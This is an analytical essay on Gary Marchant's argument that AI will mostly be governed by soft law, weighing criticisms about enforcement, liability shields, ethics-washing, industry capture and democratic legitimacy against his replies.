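# Gary Marchant's Soft Law Approach to AI: The Criticisms and His Replies

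## Marchant's case for soft law in AI governance

Soft law consists of rules that set expectations for people or companies but that no government directly enforces. It includes codes of conduct, technical standards and statements of principle, and makes up a large share of the current rules for artificial intelligence. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, expects no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time. Since 2019 he has argued that AI will be governed mostly by soft law in the meantime, and that people should therefore try to make it work.

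Marchant earned a doctorate in genetics before he trained as a lawyer. His curriculum vitae lists nine years practising environmental and administrative law in Washington, several grants on the governance of nanotechnology and membership of the National Academies' committee on human gene editing. In 2020 he became chair of a working group at the IEEE, the engineers' professional society, that drafts a standard on how organisations should govern their own AI, so he helps make some of the soft law he writes about.

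Marchant came to soft law through nanotechnology. In a podcast interview, the Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), he recalled a closed meeting about fifteen years earlier at which US federal agencies discussed how to regulate the new field. Every agency there expected to rely on soft law at first, because binding rules needed agreed definitions and measurement methods, which would take about ten years to develop. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (2021), Marchant noted that the United States still had no hard law specific to nanotechnology. This is good evidence that hard law can take a long time to arrive, but weaker evidence that soft law worked in its absence, since Marchant described the case studies that his project commissioned on nanotechnology, the life sciences and information technology as a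 mixed record, with many failures.

### Soft law, hard law and self-regulation

Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defined soft law as instruments that "set substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable by government". Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that bind those they cover and that public authorities or courts can enforce. The word "directly" matters because no agency can fine a company merely for ignoring a voluntary code, but a court, an insurer or a business partner may still penalize the company in some other way.

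Self-regulation means rules that a company or industry sets for itself, such as Google's seven AI principles of June 2018 and those of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. Much soft law comes from other sources. The IEEE approved work on fourteen private standards (voluntary technical or management standards from a non-governmental body) on subjects such as transparency and algorithmic bias. Researchers who met at Asilomar, California, in 2017 agreed on 23 principles for AI research and its uses. By 2021, 42 countries had adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. More than a dozen governments have issued non-binding guidelines for self-driving vehicles. Some bodies are hard to classify. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, for example, but it later took in Amnesty International and the American Civil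 Liberties Union.

Marchant often points out that soft law covers more than industry self-regulation. In the Carnegie Council interview, he said that European audiences in particular take "soft law" to mean industry governing itself and reject it as undemocratic, although European governments use a great deal of it. He has a point, since an objection to Google's principles does not necessarily apply to the OECD's. But the breadth of the category does not justify the company codes within it, which have to be judged on their own merits.

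### The argument of the 2019 paper

The paper opens with Elon Musk's demand of November 2017 that governments regulate AI as they do food, drugs, aircraft and cars. Marchant's reply can be set out in six steps:

1. AI crosses industries, the jurisdictions of government agencies and groups of stakeholders, which makes a coordinated regulatory response difficult.
2. Many of its risks lie outside any existing agency's mandate. Regulators traditionally deal with health, safety and the environment, while AI also raises unemployment, biased algorithms, relationships between people and machines, and existential risk from a future superintelligence.
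3. AI develops faster than any traditional rule-making system can follow. Marchant calls this the pacing problem. The uncertainty of AI's risks, benefits and direction makes it harder still to write rules in advance.
4. Governments compete with one another over AI and do not want to hold back their own industries.
5. Comprehensive regulation will therefore not come for some time, unless a disaster provokes a drastic and probably ill-fitting response. Narrow rules for particular uses are possible, and governments should pursue them, but they will not be enough.
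6. Something has to fill the gap, and at least in the short term that will be soft law.

Four years later, *Regulating Machine Learning* (Marchant 2023) repeated most of these steps and added some detail. A machine-learning system may keep changing after a regulator approves it, so inspecting it once is not enough. The US Food and Drug Administration tried to design a more flexible route for such software but concluded that its statute did not allow one. The case illustrates both the second and third steps, because an old mandate blocked an agency that wanted to adapt.

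The first four steps explain why hard law arrives late and in pieces, but not why it could never arrive. Data protection also crosses every industry, and the European Union has a general regulation for it. An agency's mandate is narrow only until a legislature widens it, so the second step depends on the third and fourth, which are meant to show that legislatures are slow or unwilling. The pacing problem itself is widely accepted. Hadfield and Clark (2023) cite Marchant for it in *Regulatory Markets*, but they think speed is only part of the trouble. In their view, statutes, regulations and court rulings are poor tools for controlling AI systems even when they come on time, and leaving technical standards to industry takes value-laden choices away from accountable public bodies. They propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services.

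The forecast in the fifth step has been fairly accurate for the United States, but less so elsewhere. Marchant wrote in 2023 that Congress had enacted no substantive controls on AI, and his most recent article on AI governance, *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, still starts from the premise that the federal government does not regulate AI and threatens the states that do. But China brought a major set of rules on algorithms into force in March 2022, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Five years may or may not count as "some time", but anyone who repeats the fifth step today has to specify which country it is about.

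The last step conflates a prediction with a recommendation. The prediction requires only that there be many soft-law instruments and few statutes, but the recommendation also requires that soft law change what companies do and that relying on it not delay the statutes whose absence justifies it. Marchant does not assume that soft law works by default, and most of his later writing is about how to make it work, though he is not very worried that it will delay statutes. He says soft law is sometimes a transitional phase that gradually "hardens" into binding rules, and cites a 2018 California resolution that expressed support for the Asilomar principles. That example is weak because the resolution binds nobody. He also cites a closer example, a report in which the House of Lords committee on AI proposed a voluntary code that could later become the basis for a statute.

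### A second-best solution

Marchant calls soft law "a second best solution" that is often the only one available, and adapts Churchill's remark about democracy to describe it as the worst form of governance except for all the others. He compares it with regulation as he knew it in practice. In the Carnegie Council interview, he said that every government programme he had worked on as a regulatory lawyer had serious flaws, from rules that kept out smaller firms to noncompliance too widespread for the government to police.

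The 2019 paper is frank about the defects. Soft law's "Achilles' heel" is that nobody can directly enforce it, and Marchant traces several other weaknesses to that one:

- Participation is incomplete. The "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not.
- Organisations sometimes use soft law for whitewashing, to make it look as if they are dealing with a problem when they are not.
- The language is often so vague and general that compliance is hard to measure.
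- The public gets less reassurance than it would from government regulation, and Marchant regards reassurance as one of regulation's real functions.

Marchant thinks some of these defects are easier to cure than others. He accepts some vagueness because the technology has so many uses and so uncertain a future. He proposes to address the lack of enforcement indirectly, through pressure from insurers, funders, journals, courts and consumer protection agencies. The number of codes is also a problem, because a company that faces hundreds of overlapping ones cannot tell which to follow. To address this, Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach propose a Governance Coordinating Committee that would collect the existing programmes in one place, look for gaps and contradictions, score how well each programme meets its own goals, and bring the parties together over problems that nobody has taken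 up. The paper leaves open who would pay for the committee and how it would earn trust.

Marchant weighs these defects against four advantages of soft law: speed, room for experiment, a more cooperative relationship among the parties, and freedom from the limits of any one agency's mandate or any one country's borders. Speed matters most because the pacing problem is central to his case, but his own examples give reason for some caution about it. South Korea began work on a robot ethics charter in 2007 and had never posted a final version online when Marchant wrote twelve years later. The fourteen IEEE standards were due by the end of 2021, yet he still described the series as under development in February 2023. A company can publish principles quickly, but a detailed standard that many parties have to agree on takes years, and that is the kind of soft law most likely to contain something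 a court or an auditor could use.

### The database of 634 programs

Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a policy researcher then at Arizona State, built a database to find out what soft law for AI consisted of, and published it in 2021. They used a scoping review, a broad search that maps a field without first grading the quality of what it finds. They found 634 programmes that met the definition of soft law, dealt with the governance or management of AI methods or applications, and had appeared by 31 December 2019. According to *Soft law 2.0*, a summary of the project on the OECD's website, the team described each programme with 14 variables, such as its origin and type, and labelled its text using 15 themes and 78 sub-themes.

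| Type of programme | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations or strategies | 344 | 54% |
| Principles | 158 | 25% |
| Standards | 60 | 9% |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 | 4% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3% |
| Certification or voluntary programmes | 16 | 3% |
| Voluntary moratoria or bans | 12 | 2% |

Almost four in five programmes were recommendations, strategies or principles, the forms most prone to vagueness. Standards and certification schemes, which contain requirements that outsiders can check, made up about one in eight. The most common theme was education and the displacement of labour, which suggests that much of the collection is advice on public policy and sets few requirements for developers.

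Governments produced more soft law than Gutierrez and Marchant had expected. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, the two reported that public bodies created 36% of the programmes and that alliances of government, business and non-profits created another 21%. In the United States, governments and private companies each led a little under a quarter of the programmes, while in Europe governments alone led 51% and companies alone about 1%. These figures support Marchant's claim that soft law is much broader than self-regulation. They do not measure influence, though, because they count a little-read strategy paper the same as the internal rules of a company whose products reach a billion people.

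Only about 31% of the programmes, or roughly 200, publicly disclosed any means of implementation or enforcement, and this figure has mattered most in the later debate. The researchers set a low bar, counting staff training, an internal committee, a budget or a set of indicators as well as third-party verification. Marchant said in the interview that even the programmes with such mechanisms varied in effectiveness, and he described a "crisis" in soft law, with too many principles and too little implementation.

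The database stops in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover the commitments companies have made over today's large models. The search focused on English-language programmes, with Google Translate used for some of the rest, so it probably undercounts programmes from non-English-speaking countries. The database also includes only what organisations disclosed. Some programmes may have had working mechanisms that they never published, in which case the 31% figure is too low, though it may well overstate how many had mechanisms that constrain anyone. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclosed that the Charles Koch Foundation, an American philanthropy known for supporting free-market causes, funded the Arizona State project behind the 2021 journal issue on AI soft law that they edited.

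Newer surveys support the descriptive half of Marchant's case. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds that soft law for AI has grown faster than hard law and cites a later dataset, which Marchant co-authored, of more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 101 governance instruments. It calls soft law "the hardest working tier" and counts only six regulations or similar rules made under a statute. Its categories differ slightly from Marchant's, because it treats some recommendations as enforceable soft law when the body that issued them has enforcement powers. Even so, those jurisdictions still rely heavily on soft law seven years after the 2019 paper.

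Soft law is common, but that does not make it adequate. Critics object that it is weakly enforced, serves as public relations, is shaped by industry, lacks democratic authority and cannot contain severe risks. Most of them criticize soft law or AI ethics codes in general and do not name Marchant.

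## Weak enforcement and the reply that others can enforce

Marchant concedes the objection's premise that nobody has to comply with soft law. Complying costs money and sometimes reduces revenue, so a company will comply only when it expects to gain more than it loses. The companies whose products do the most harm often have the most to lose by changing them, so voluntary rules restrain those companies least.

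Marchant accepts nearly all of this. In the Carnegie Council interview, he said that a company with no incentive to do the right thing probably won't do it, and he blamed missing incentives for many of the failures in his project's case studies. In a Carnegie Council article the same year, he also granted that AI is a hard case, because guidelines work better when every company gains by following them, and some AI guidelines ask companies to give up profit, for example by not using AI to manipulate people. He replies that bodies other than governments can supply the missing incentive. Since most of the programmes in his database disclosed no means of implementation, that incentive would usually have to come from outside the programme.

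### Journals, funders and business partners

Marchant's favourite example is stem cell research, where leading journals, including the Nature group's, publish work only if the researchers followed the field's guidelines. Scientists who ignore the guidelines can't publish in those journals, which seriously harms their careers. In 2019 Marchant suggested that AI journals and grant-making agencies could set similar conditions, and that universities could check compliance in annual staff evaluations.

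Enforcement by journals and funders works on people who need a journal or a grant, but a large AI company needs neither. It can announce a model on its own website, pay for research from revenue or investment, and keep its methods secret. Journals and funders may influence the academic work that companies draw on, but they cannot delay a product's release.

Business partners come closer to being able to enforce soft law. As a regulatory lawyer, Marchant saw companies that worried about misuse of their products impose voluntary rules through their supply chains, and he suggests that AI developers do the same to their users. A user who refuses could lose access to the system. But this does not restrain the developers themselves. For that, customers would have to demand certification before they buy. A government department or a large bank might be able to insist on it, but most customers have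 little leverage when only a few companies sell what they need.

### Insurers

An insurer can make a risk management programme a condition of liability cover. A company that refuses has to pay more or bear the cost of lawsuits itself. In a 2021 interview, Marchant said that insurers had played a "huge role" in nanotechnology because they could impose requirements at once. But in *Nanotechnology, Soft Law, Tort Liability and Insurance* (2014), he had called companies' uptake of voluntary programmes "quite limited" and written that insurers *should* insist on them. Insurers may have become more active in the next seven years, but he offered no figures in the interview, and nanotechnology is weaker evidence for enforcement by insurers than his later remarks suggest.

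AI is also difficult to insure. *Operational Agency* (2026) says that insurers could one day act as private regulators by auditing systems and refusing to cover unsafe designs, but finds that they currently struggle to price policies because AI systems are opaque and unpredictable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that legal risk is highly correlated. A fire usually damages one insured building, whereas a single court ruling can raise the duty of care for every AI company an insurer covers.

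Some insurers now sell liability products specific to AI, and *Acting with AI* (2026) cites Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB as an example. Others can exclude generative AI from general liability cover, using forms that Verisk, a firm that drafts standard policy wording, issued in January 2026, according to State of AI's *Compliance and Regulatory Landscape for AI-Generated Code*, an unsigned web guide. An exclusion gives a company no reason to follow a standard unless another insurer offers the missing cover on condition that it does. The richest AI companies can also choose to carry their own losses, so insurers probably have more influence over smaller developers and ordinary businesses that use AI.

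### The Federal Trade Commission and the threat of legislation

The US Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices. If a company publicly commits to a code of conduct and then ignores it, the Commission can treat the broken promise as deception, even though the code itself is not legally binding. This power covers companies of any size, but only if they have made a definite promise. A pledge to "take safety seriously" is too vague to give the Commission much to test.

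Lawyers have noticed the danger of promising too much. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, advises companies to be cautious when describing their commitment to AI best practices. This is sensible advice for any one client, but if most companies follow it, the threat of enforcement will make voluntary codes vaguer. Marchant had already listed vagueness as one of their defects.

Legislatures can make evasion harder. Fryc reports in *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey of state laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to disclose whether and how far they incorporate recognised standards. Regulators can then check a specific statement, but in that case the soft law has force because a statute requires the disclosure.

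The threat of legislation can also push companies to adopt voluntary rules. In the Carnegie Council interview, Marchant's colleague Gutierrez recalled that the video game industry created its own rating board to avoid labels mandated by Congress. Even the largest AI company has reason to fear a statute. But Marchant predicts that no comprehensive regulation is coming soon, and a company that agrees with him has little reason to adopt voluntary rules to prevent it.

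### Standards as swords and shields in court

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, reaches more companies than the other channels because plaintiffs can sue a company of any size, whether or not it made a promise. In *Swords and Shields*, Marchant (2025) analyzes how private standards could affect such suits, using autonomous vehicles as the test case.

Several standards bodies have written safety standards for autonomous vehicles. One standard, UL 4600, requires a written "safety case" consisting of claims about the hazards the vehicle must avoid, an argument that it avoids them, and evidence such as test results. Experts from the manufacturers helped write the standards, yet Marchant found that no manufacturer had publicly committed to any of them. Companies adopt a standard for plugs because otherwise their products wouldn't fit those of other companies. Safety standards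 cost money and bring no such benefit, so Marchant looks to the courts to give companies an incentive to adopt them.

A plaintiff in a vehicle case usually claims negligence, meaning that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, or a design defect, meaning that the product was not reasonably safe. Either way a judge or jury has to decide what was reasonable, and few of them can assess a vehicle's software. A private standard gives them a benchmark. Marchant argues that conformity should be a partial shield for the manufacturer and non-conformity a partial sword for the plaintiff. Older cases about simpler products support him:

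- In *Donlon v. Gluck Group* (2011), a staircase did not meet a voluntary standard from the standards body ASTM. A federal court in New Jersey held that this was enough evidence of a defect to go to a jury, although the jury could reject it.
- In *Alderman v. Wysong & Miles* (1986), a Florida appeal court let the maker of a metalworking machine cite voluntary standards to show that its design was not defective. It would not accept them as proof of the industry's standard of care, because the industry as a whole had not recognised them.
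- In *Drabik v. Stanley-Bostitch* (1993), a federal appeals court said that compliance with industry standards and custom "serves to negate conscious disregard" for safety.

*Drabik* concerned punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish reckless or wanton conduct. Marchant thinks the shield is strongest against these awards, because a company that followed the best available safety guidance can hardly have been reckless, even if its product was defective. He also thinks makers of autonomous vehicles have particular reason to fear them, because jurors distrust exotic technology and are harsh towards products that were sold as safer and then hurt someone. However, in *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), Tennessee's supreme court held that proof of conscious disregard for serious risks can, in rare cases, outweigh the fact that a practice was common in the industry.

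Pennsylvania departs from the general rule. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), its supreme court barred manufacturers from citing compliance with industry standards to defend a design in strict liability cases, where the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. The court reasoned that compliance is evidence about the manufacturer's conduct, not the product. A defence lawyer whom Marchant quotes called Pennsylvania the only state that excludes such evidence from defendants but not from plaintiffs. If that is right, plaintiffs in strict liability cases there can cite a company's failure to follow a standard, even though companies cannot cite their compliance. Defendants can still use standards in negligence cases.

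Marchant himself lists several practical difficulties. Standards may compete, and a company may meet only some of the five main ones for autonomous vehicles. No third party yet certifies conformity with them, so a jury may not be able to tell whether a company did what it said. Standards bodies also draw most of their technical experts from industry, which may bias the standards. Perhaps the most awkward question he raises for his own argument is how widely an industry must adopt a standard before courts should count it. Courts give less weight to standards that an industry has not generally accepted, as *Alderman* illustrates. Marchant wants the shield to bring about adoption, but it becomes strong only after many companies have adopted the standard, so the first company to conform gets the least protection. A plaintiff also cannot tell the jury that the defendant's competitors all met the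 standard if none of them has committed to it.

### How courts have treated standards

Marchant chose his cases to make an argument, so they cannot show how often standards decide a suit. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) offer better evidence in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*. They argue that the general policy debate over AI standards concentrates on regulation and neglects tort. They searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability" and found 107 reported cases with a relevant discussion. Compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive, and non-compliance was rarely enough by itself. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), for instance, the court treated industry standards as "mere evidence" of negligence but gave more weight to a condition in a government permit. The parties often argued about whether the jury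 should hear about a standard at all.

Hurwitz and Lu say that their sample is not comprehensive and is too small for econometric analysis. It omits unreported cases and cannot show how standards affect suits that settle early, where a clear record of conformity might matter a good deal. They also used ChatGPT to look for further patterns in their case summaries and outlines and to write a first draft, which they revised. The survey is a reasonable guide to what judges say about standards in published opinions, but it does not reliably estimate how much conforming to standards improves a company's odds in court.

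The main finding is consistent with Marchant's position, since he claims only a partial effect. It does little to weaken his argument about punitive damages, which depend on the company's state of mind. It counts against stronger claims, such as Fryc's that following widely adopted standards can "prove dispositive" in most strict liability cases about AI.

Hurwitz and Lu's conclusion about AI is less favourable to Marchant. Most standards became important in court late in a technology's life, after engineers had settled on common methods and learned from accidents. AI standards are arriving before either has happened. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect courts to use them as material for expert witnesses and as benchmarks for what was feasible, but not as safe harbours. Their prediction is based on older technologies, but it fits the weight courts give to general acceptance.

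A standard's source may also affect how much weight it carries in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that US courts rarely refer to ISO 27001, a private cybersecurity standard, and usually turn to the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It predicts the same for AI, with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework counting for more than the private standard ISO 42001. If so, the most useful soft law in American courts will be a government document. That supports Marchant's view that soft law is more than self-regulation, but it also means that the private standards he helps to write will be less useful there.

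A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the weight courts give a standard. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of facing a suit in which punitive damages, if awarded, would be $20 million. Suppose also that conforming to a standard cuts the chance of that award, if the company is sued, from 50% to 10%.

- Expected cost without conformity: 0.10 × 0.50 × $20 million = $1 million.
- Expected cost with conformity: 0.10 × 0.10 × $20 million = $0.2 million.

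The expected saving is $0.8 million. A company that considers nothing else will adopt a standard that costs $0.5 million and reject one that costs $2 million. Suppose the standard is new and courts are wary of it, so conforming to it cuts the chance of an award only to 40%. The saving falls to $0.2 million, and the company rejects the cheaper standard too. Real companies also consider compensation, reputation and the accidents that a standard might prevent, so these figures understate the case for adoption. But the incentive still favours cheap standards over demanding ones, and it is weakest while a standard is new.

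### Shields written into state law

A legislature can decide in advance how much a standard counts in a lawsuit. *Swords and Shields* had already recommended that states recognise the significance of private standards in civil suits, especially for punitive damages. *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, which Marchant wrote with Buckwald, goes further and proposes that states grant a liability shield to AI systems that conform to recognised, comprehensive risk management standards. The shield would give companies a reason to manage their risks, and states would not have to write detailed and conflicting rules of their own.

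The proposal would largely solve the first adopter's problem, because a company could rely on the statute before its competitors had conformed. Other difficulties from the 2025 article would remain. Someone would have to decide which standards qualify and check that companies meet them. A company could also follow a risk management standard and still miss the danger that hurts someone, because such standards mostly describe how an organisation should find and handle risks. Marchant notes that courts may exclude a standard that does not address the risk in question, but a statutory shield might apply anyway.

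Several states already give voluntary frameworks some legal weight, and Fryc's survey shows how much they differ:

| State | What the law does with voluntary frameworks |
|---|---|
| Texas | Gives developers and deployers a defence if they comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one |
| Colorado (original 2024 act) | Requires deployers to align their risk programme with a recognised framework, and offers a defence for compliance |
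| California | Requires frontier developers to disclose whether and how far they incorporate recognised standards |
| New York | Requires developers to disclose how they handle such standards |
| Montana | Requires deployers in critical infrastructure to consider such standards in their risk framework |

Colorado is an uncertain precedent. Its act also gave companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO 42001 a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, and it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act Sets the Standard for AI Governance*. But a state working group proposed removing the references to outside standards. The original defence was also narrower than the shield Marchant and Buckwald propose, because it applied to actions by the state's attorney general and not to suits by injured people.

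Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont come closer to their idea. They would protect developers from product liability suits if the developers follow industry best practice for testing and auditing and give the attorney general a data sheet on foreseeable risks and adversarial test results. California's SB 813, which would have set up voluntary certification by independent panels, did not fully advance in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that its backers planned a new version with a different form of legal protection. Cybersecurity law offers an older model. Mondaq's *Reducing Your Exposure Liability Limitations for Cybersecurity Compliant Organizations* describes how Ohio gives organisations with a qualifying security programme a defence to tort claims over data breaches.

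### How much of the threat a shield removes

Marchant's argument about tort law relies on companies' fear of lawsuits, and a shield reduces that fear. How much this weakens his argument depends on how much liability the shield removes. Suppose the invented company also faces $30 million in compensation, with a 50% chance of having to pay if someone sues. A complete shield would save it $1 million in expected punitive damages and $1.5 million in expected compensation, so it would adopt even the standard that costs $2 million. But tort law would then give it no financial reason to fix a danger that the standard had missed.

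Ronen Avraham, who reviewed *Swords and Shields* in Jotwell, sees the same danger. He endorses a partial shield but warns that full immunity for manufacturers, under standards they helped shape, would deter too little and invite industry capture. Avraham has proposed complete immunity for doctors who follow certain clinical guidelines, but he would make those who write the guidelines liable for setting them badly. Neither *Swords and Shields* nor the state laws in the table make standards bodies liable for bad standards.

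Drafters can keep part of the threat in other ways. Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance Into Action* proposes a safe harbour from all tort liability for AI developers that licensed private bodies certify and audit every year. A developer would lose this protection for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. People harmed by ordinary carelessness would still have no remedy in tort, and the scheme relies heavily on the auditors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that certification may have little to do with actual risk and may be easy to game.

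A shield limited to punitive damages is safer, because the company must still compensate people for harm that the standard failed to prevent. By reducing legal uncertainty, such a shield could also make insurers more willing to cover AI companies and to set conditions for coverage. A company with complete immunity would have much less reason to buy liability insurance, and insurers would lose most of their leverage over it.

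## Ethics-washing, industry control and democratic legitimacy

Better enforcement would not answer every objection to soft law, since a court or an insurer can enforce a bad rule as easily as a good one. Critics make three further charges, which they often run together:

- Ethics-washing means publishing ethical commitments to look responsible without changing conduct.
- Industry capture means that companies control the making of the rules that should restrain them.
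- The legitimacy charge holds that even good rules lack authority if no body accountable to the public chose them.

A voluntary code for AI hiring tools could be open to any one of these three charges without the other two. Suppose a parliament commissions a strict code from independent experts and adopts it as guidance, and a software company endorses the code but ignores it. The company is ethics-washing, but nobody captured the process and an elected body chose the rules. Now suppose software companies write a weak code themselves, persuade parliament to adopt it, and follow it fully. The companies have captured the process, but they are not ethics-washing because they do what they promised. Finally, suppose university researchers write a strict code and every company obeys it. The code still lacks democratic legitimacy, because researchers whom voters cannot remove decided how large a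 gap between men's and women's selection rates is tolerable.

The remedies also differ, because an audit would catch a company that ignores its code but not companies that follow a weak code they wrote themselves.

### Ethics as a substitute for law

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that governments unable or unwilling to regulate technology had begun to offer "ethics" as the easy option, and that ethics had become a new name for industry self-regulation. One of his examples is a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. The same speaker blamed the British government for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people was shared without a legal basis. Wagner also criticised the European Commission for planning voluntary ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.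 Because people cannot enforce such guidelines in court, he called the resulting rights "potential" rights. His criticism therefore applies to government soft law too, so Marchant cannot answer it by pointing out that soft law is broader than self-regulation.

Promises can also fail when companies mean them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published principles for AI, many of them close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacks four things that allow medicine to work with such principles: shared aims and duties to the patient, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. The medical profession may sanction a doctor who neglects a patient, while a developer in a private company answers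 to managers and shareholders. Companies can also disagree about what words like "fairness" mean, so two of them can sincerely promise fair systems and build incompatible ones.

Mittelstadt added that company declarations give policy-makers a reason not to pursue new regulation. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, likewise described people using the word "ethics" to support deregulation. But she objected to "ethics bashing", the habit of dismissing moral reasoning because companies abuse the word.

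Wagner wrote before Marchant's 2019 paper, and Mittelstadt and Bietti discuss AI ethics in general, but their argument bears on his. Marchant expects soft law to fill a gap until statutes arrive, and these critics suspect that it helps to delay them. In the Carnegie Council interview, his collaborator Wallach asked whether industry might use the illusion of soft law to thwart regulation. "Absolutely", Marchant replied, and he said of ethics-washing that there was "no question that occurs". Gutierrez explained the scarcity of hard law differently, saying that far more people have to agree on a statute than on a code. Both explanations may be true, and they are hard to separate because legislatures seldom record why they failed to act.

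### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments included having people attack the companies' models before release to find weaknesses, protecting model weights (the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model), helping users identify AI-generated content, and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety.

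Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. They searched for documents that each company had itself published by the end of 2024, and gave it a point only if those documents were enough to show that it had met the indicator.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

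A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about what they did, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some of the companies that scored zero on weight security do little model development, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. A high score also does not prove that a promise changed what a company did, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without one. The scores are stronger evidence for the narrower complaint that, almost eighteen months after the first companies signed, an outsider who relied on their publications could confirm only about half of what the signatories had promised.

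Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments. The wording was vague, companies with very different businesses made the same promises, and nobody set up a way to monitor the results. They recommend precise goals, commitments that fit each company's role, and public evidence, such as a report six months after signing.

The companies' commitments outlasted a more forceful instrument, President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025. Soft law can evidently survive a change of government, but it is also easy to leave promises in place when nobody monitors them.

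### Soft Law 2.0

Marchant told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that companies had earned the public's distrust, citing Boeing, Facebook and Theranos, and that people would not be satisfied when a company simply announced its principles. He and Gutierrez propose a remedy they call Soft Law 2.0, in which designers build into a programme, from the start, a reason to comply and the means to carry it out.

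In the same interview, Gutierrez described three incentives behind the successful programmes in older technologies. A government may issue soft law and warn companies that binding rules will follow if they ignore it. An industry may write its own rules to avoid binding ones, as video game publishers did with their rating board. Or companies may comply because it improves their reputation or gives them some protection in lawsuits.

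Two of these incentives depend on a credible threat of hard law. The rating board, Gutierrez's example of success, is also a clear case of what Wagner calls an escape from regulation. Whether it deserves praise depends on whether the industry's labels did what Congress wanted. Parents can at least see whether a game carries a label, but they have no comparable way to see whether an AI company has been "fair".

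For the means of carrying a programme out, *Soft law 2.0* sorts the mechanisms that Gutierrez and Marchant found in their database into a grid. Levers are actions that put a programme into effect, and roles are the people who take them. Either can come from inside the organisation or from independent outsiders. Some examples:

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Levers | Staff training, written procedures, a budget | Verification by a third party |
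| Roles | A champion for the issue, a dedicated unit, a committee, committed top executives | A committee of outsiders |

The internal mechanisms matter, and Marchant said that programmes work less well when an organisation's leaders do not support them. But a company that wants to look responsible can appoint a champion and a committee as easily as it can publish principles, so the external mechanisms do more to answer the charge of ethics-washing. Even outside committees can be fragile. Google announced an external AI ethics council in 2019 and dissolved it within weeks, after employees objected to one of its members.

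Wagner proposed a test for telling serious ethical commitments from empty ones. A serious programme involves outsiders early and regularly, submits to independent oversight, explains its decisions, and justifies its choice of values. It also does not replace fundamental rights, and it states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Soft Law 2.0 meets much of the first half of this test, particularly because Marchant wants non-governmental organisations and think tanks to have an equal say in adopting the rules. Nothing in the grid corresponds to the last two requirements. A programme could use every mechanism in the grid and still serve as an excuse not to legislate. Gutierrez and Marchant list "substitute" for regulation among the proper uses of soft law.

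Soft Law 2.0 has also not yet been tested. Its creators say that more experiments and research are needed to learn which combinations of mechanisms work best. The White House commitments show what happens when a programme has prominent signatories but almost none of the external mechanisms. They don't show how much those mechanisms would have improved companies' conduct.

### Who writes the standards

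A programme with good incentives and honest auditors may still contain rules that suit the companies it covers. The complaint about capture is most serious for private standards, because writing them takes technical knowledge that companies have and most of their critics lack. According to Hadfield and Clark, most members of the technical committees at ISO, the international standards body, are engineers, and most of those engineers work for companies that will adopt the standards.

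Large companies also have more money to spend on standards work. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, note that these companies often employ specialists who work only on standards and can respond to every proposal. A charity may be allowed to attend but have no staff to send. A large company can also shape a standard so that it raises smaller rivals' costs, and members with less expertise may not notice.

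Voting rules do not necessarily protect the minority. Standards bodies usually require consensus, defined as the absence of sustained opposition from any important group, rather than unanimity. Mueller and Yoo imagine a committee in which civil society groups hold 15% of the seats, and most of them object to a draft that nearly everyone else supports. The committee can still declare a consensus if it has made a genuine effort to consider the objections.

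Marchant agrees that "who is at the table" is a problem for standards bodies. Part of his reply is that governments lead many soft-law programmes, but this does little to address the problem in private standards, which his recent work on liability relies on. The government programmes don't represent everyone either. *Soft law 2.0* reports that about 54% of all programmes came from the United States, Europe or international organisations, while sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia contributed the fewest.

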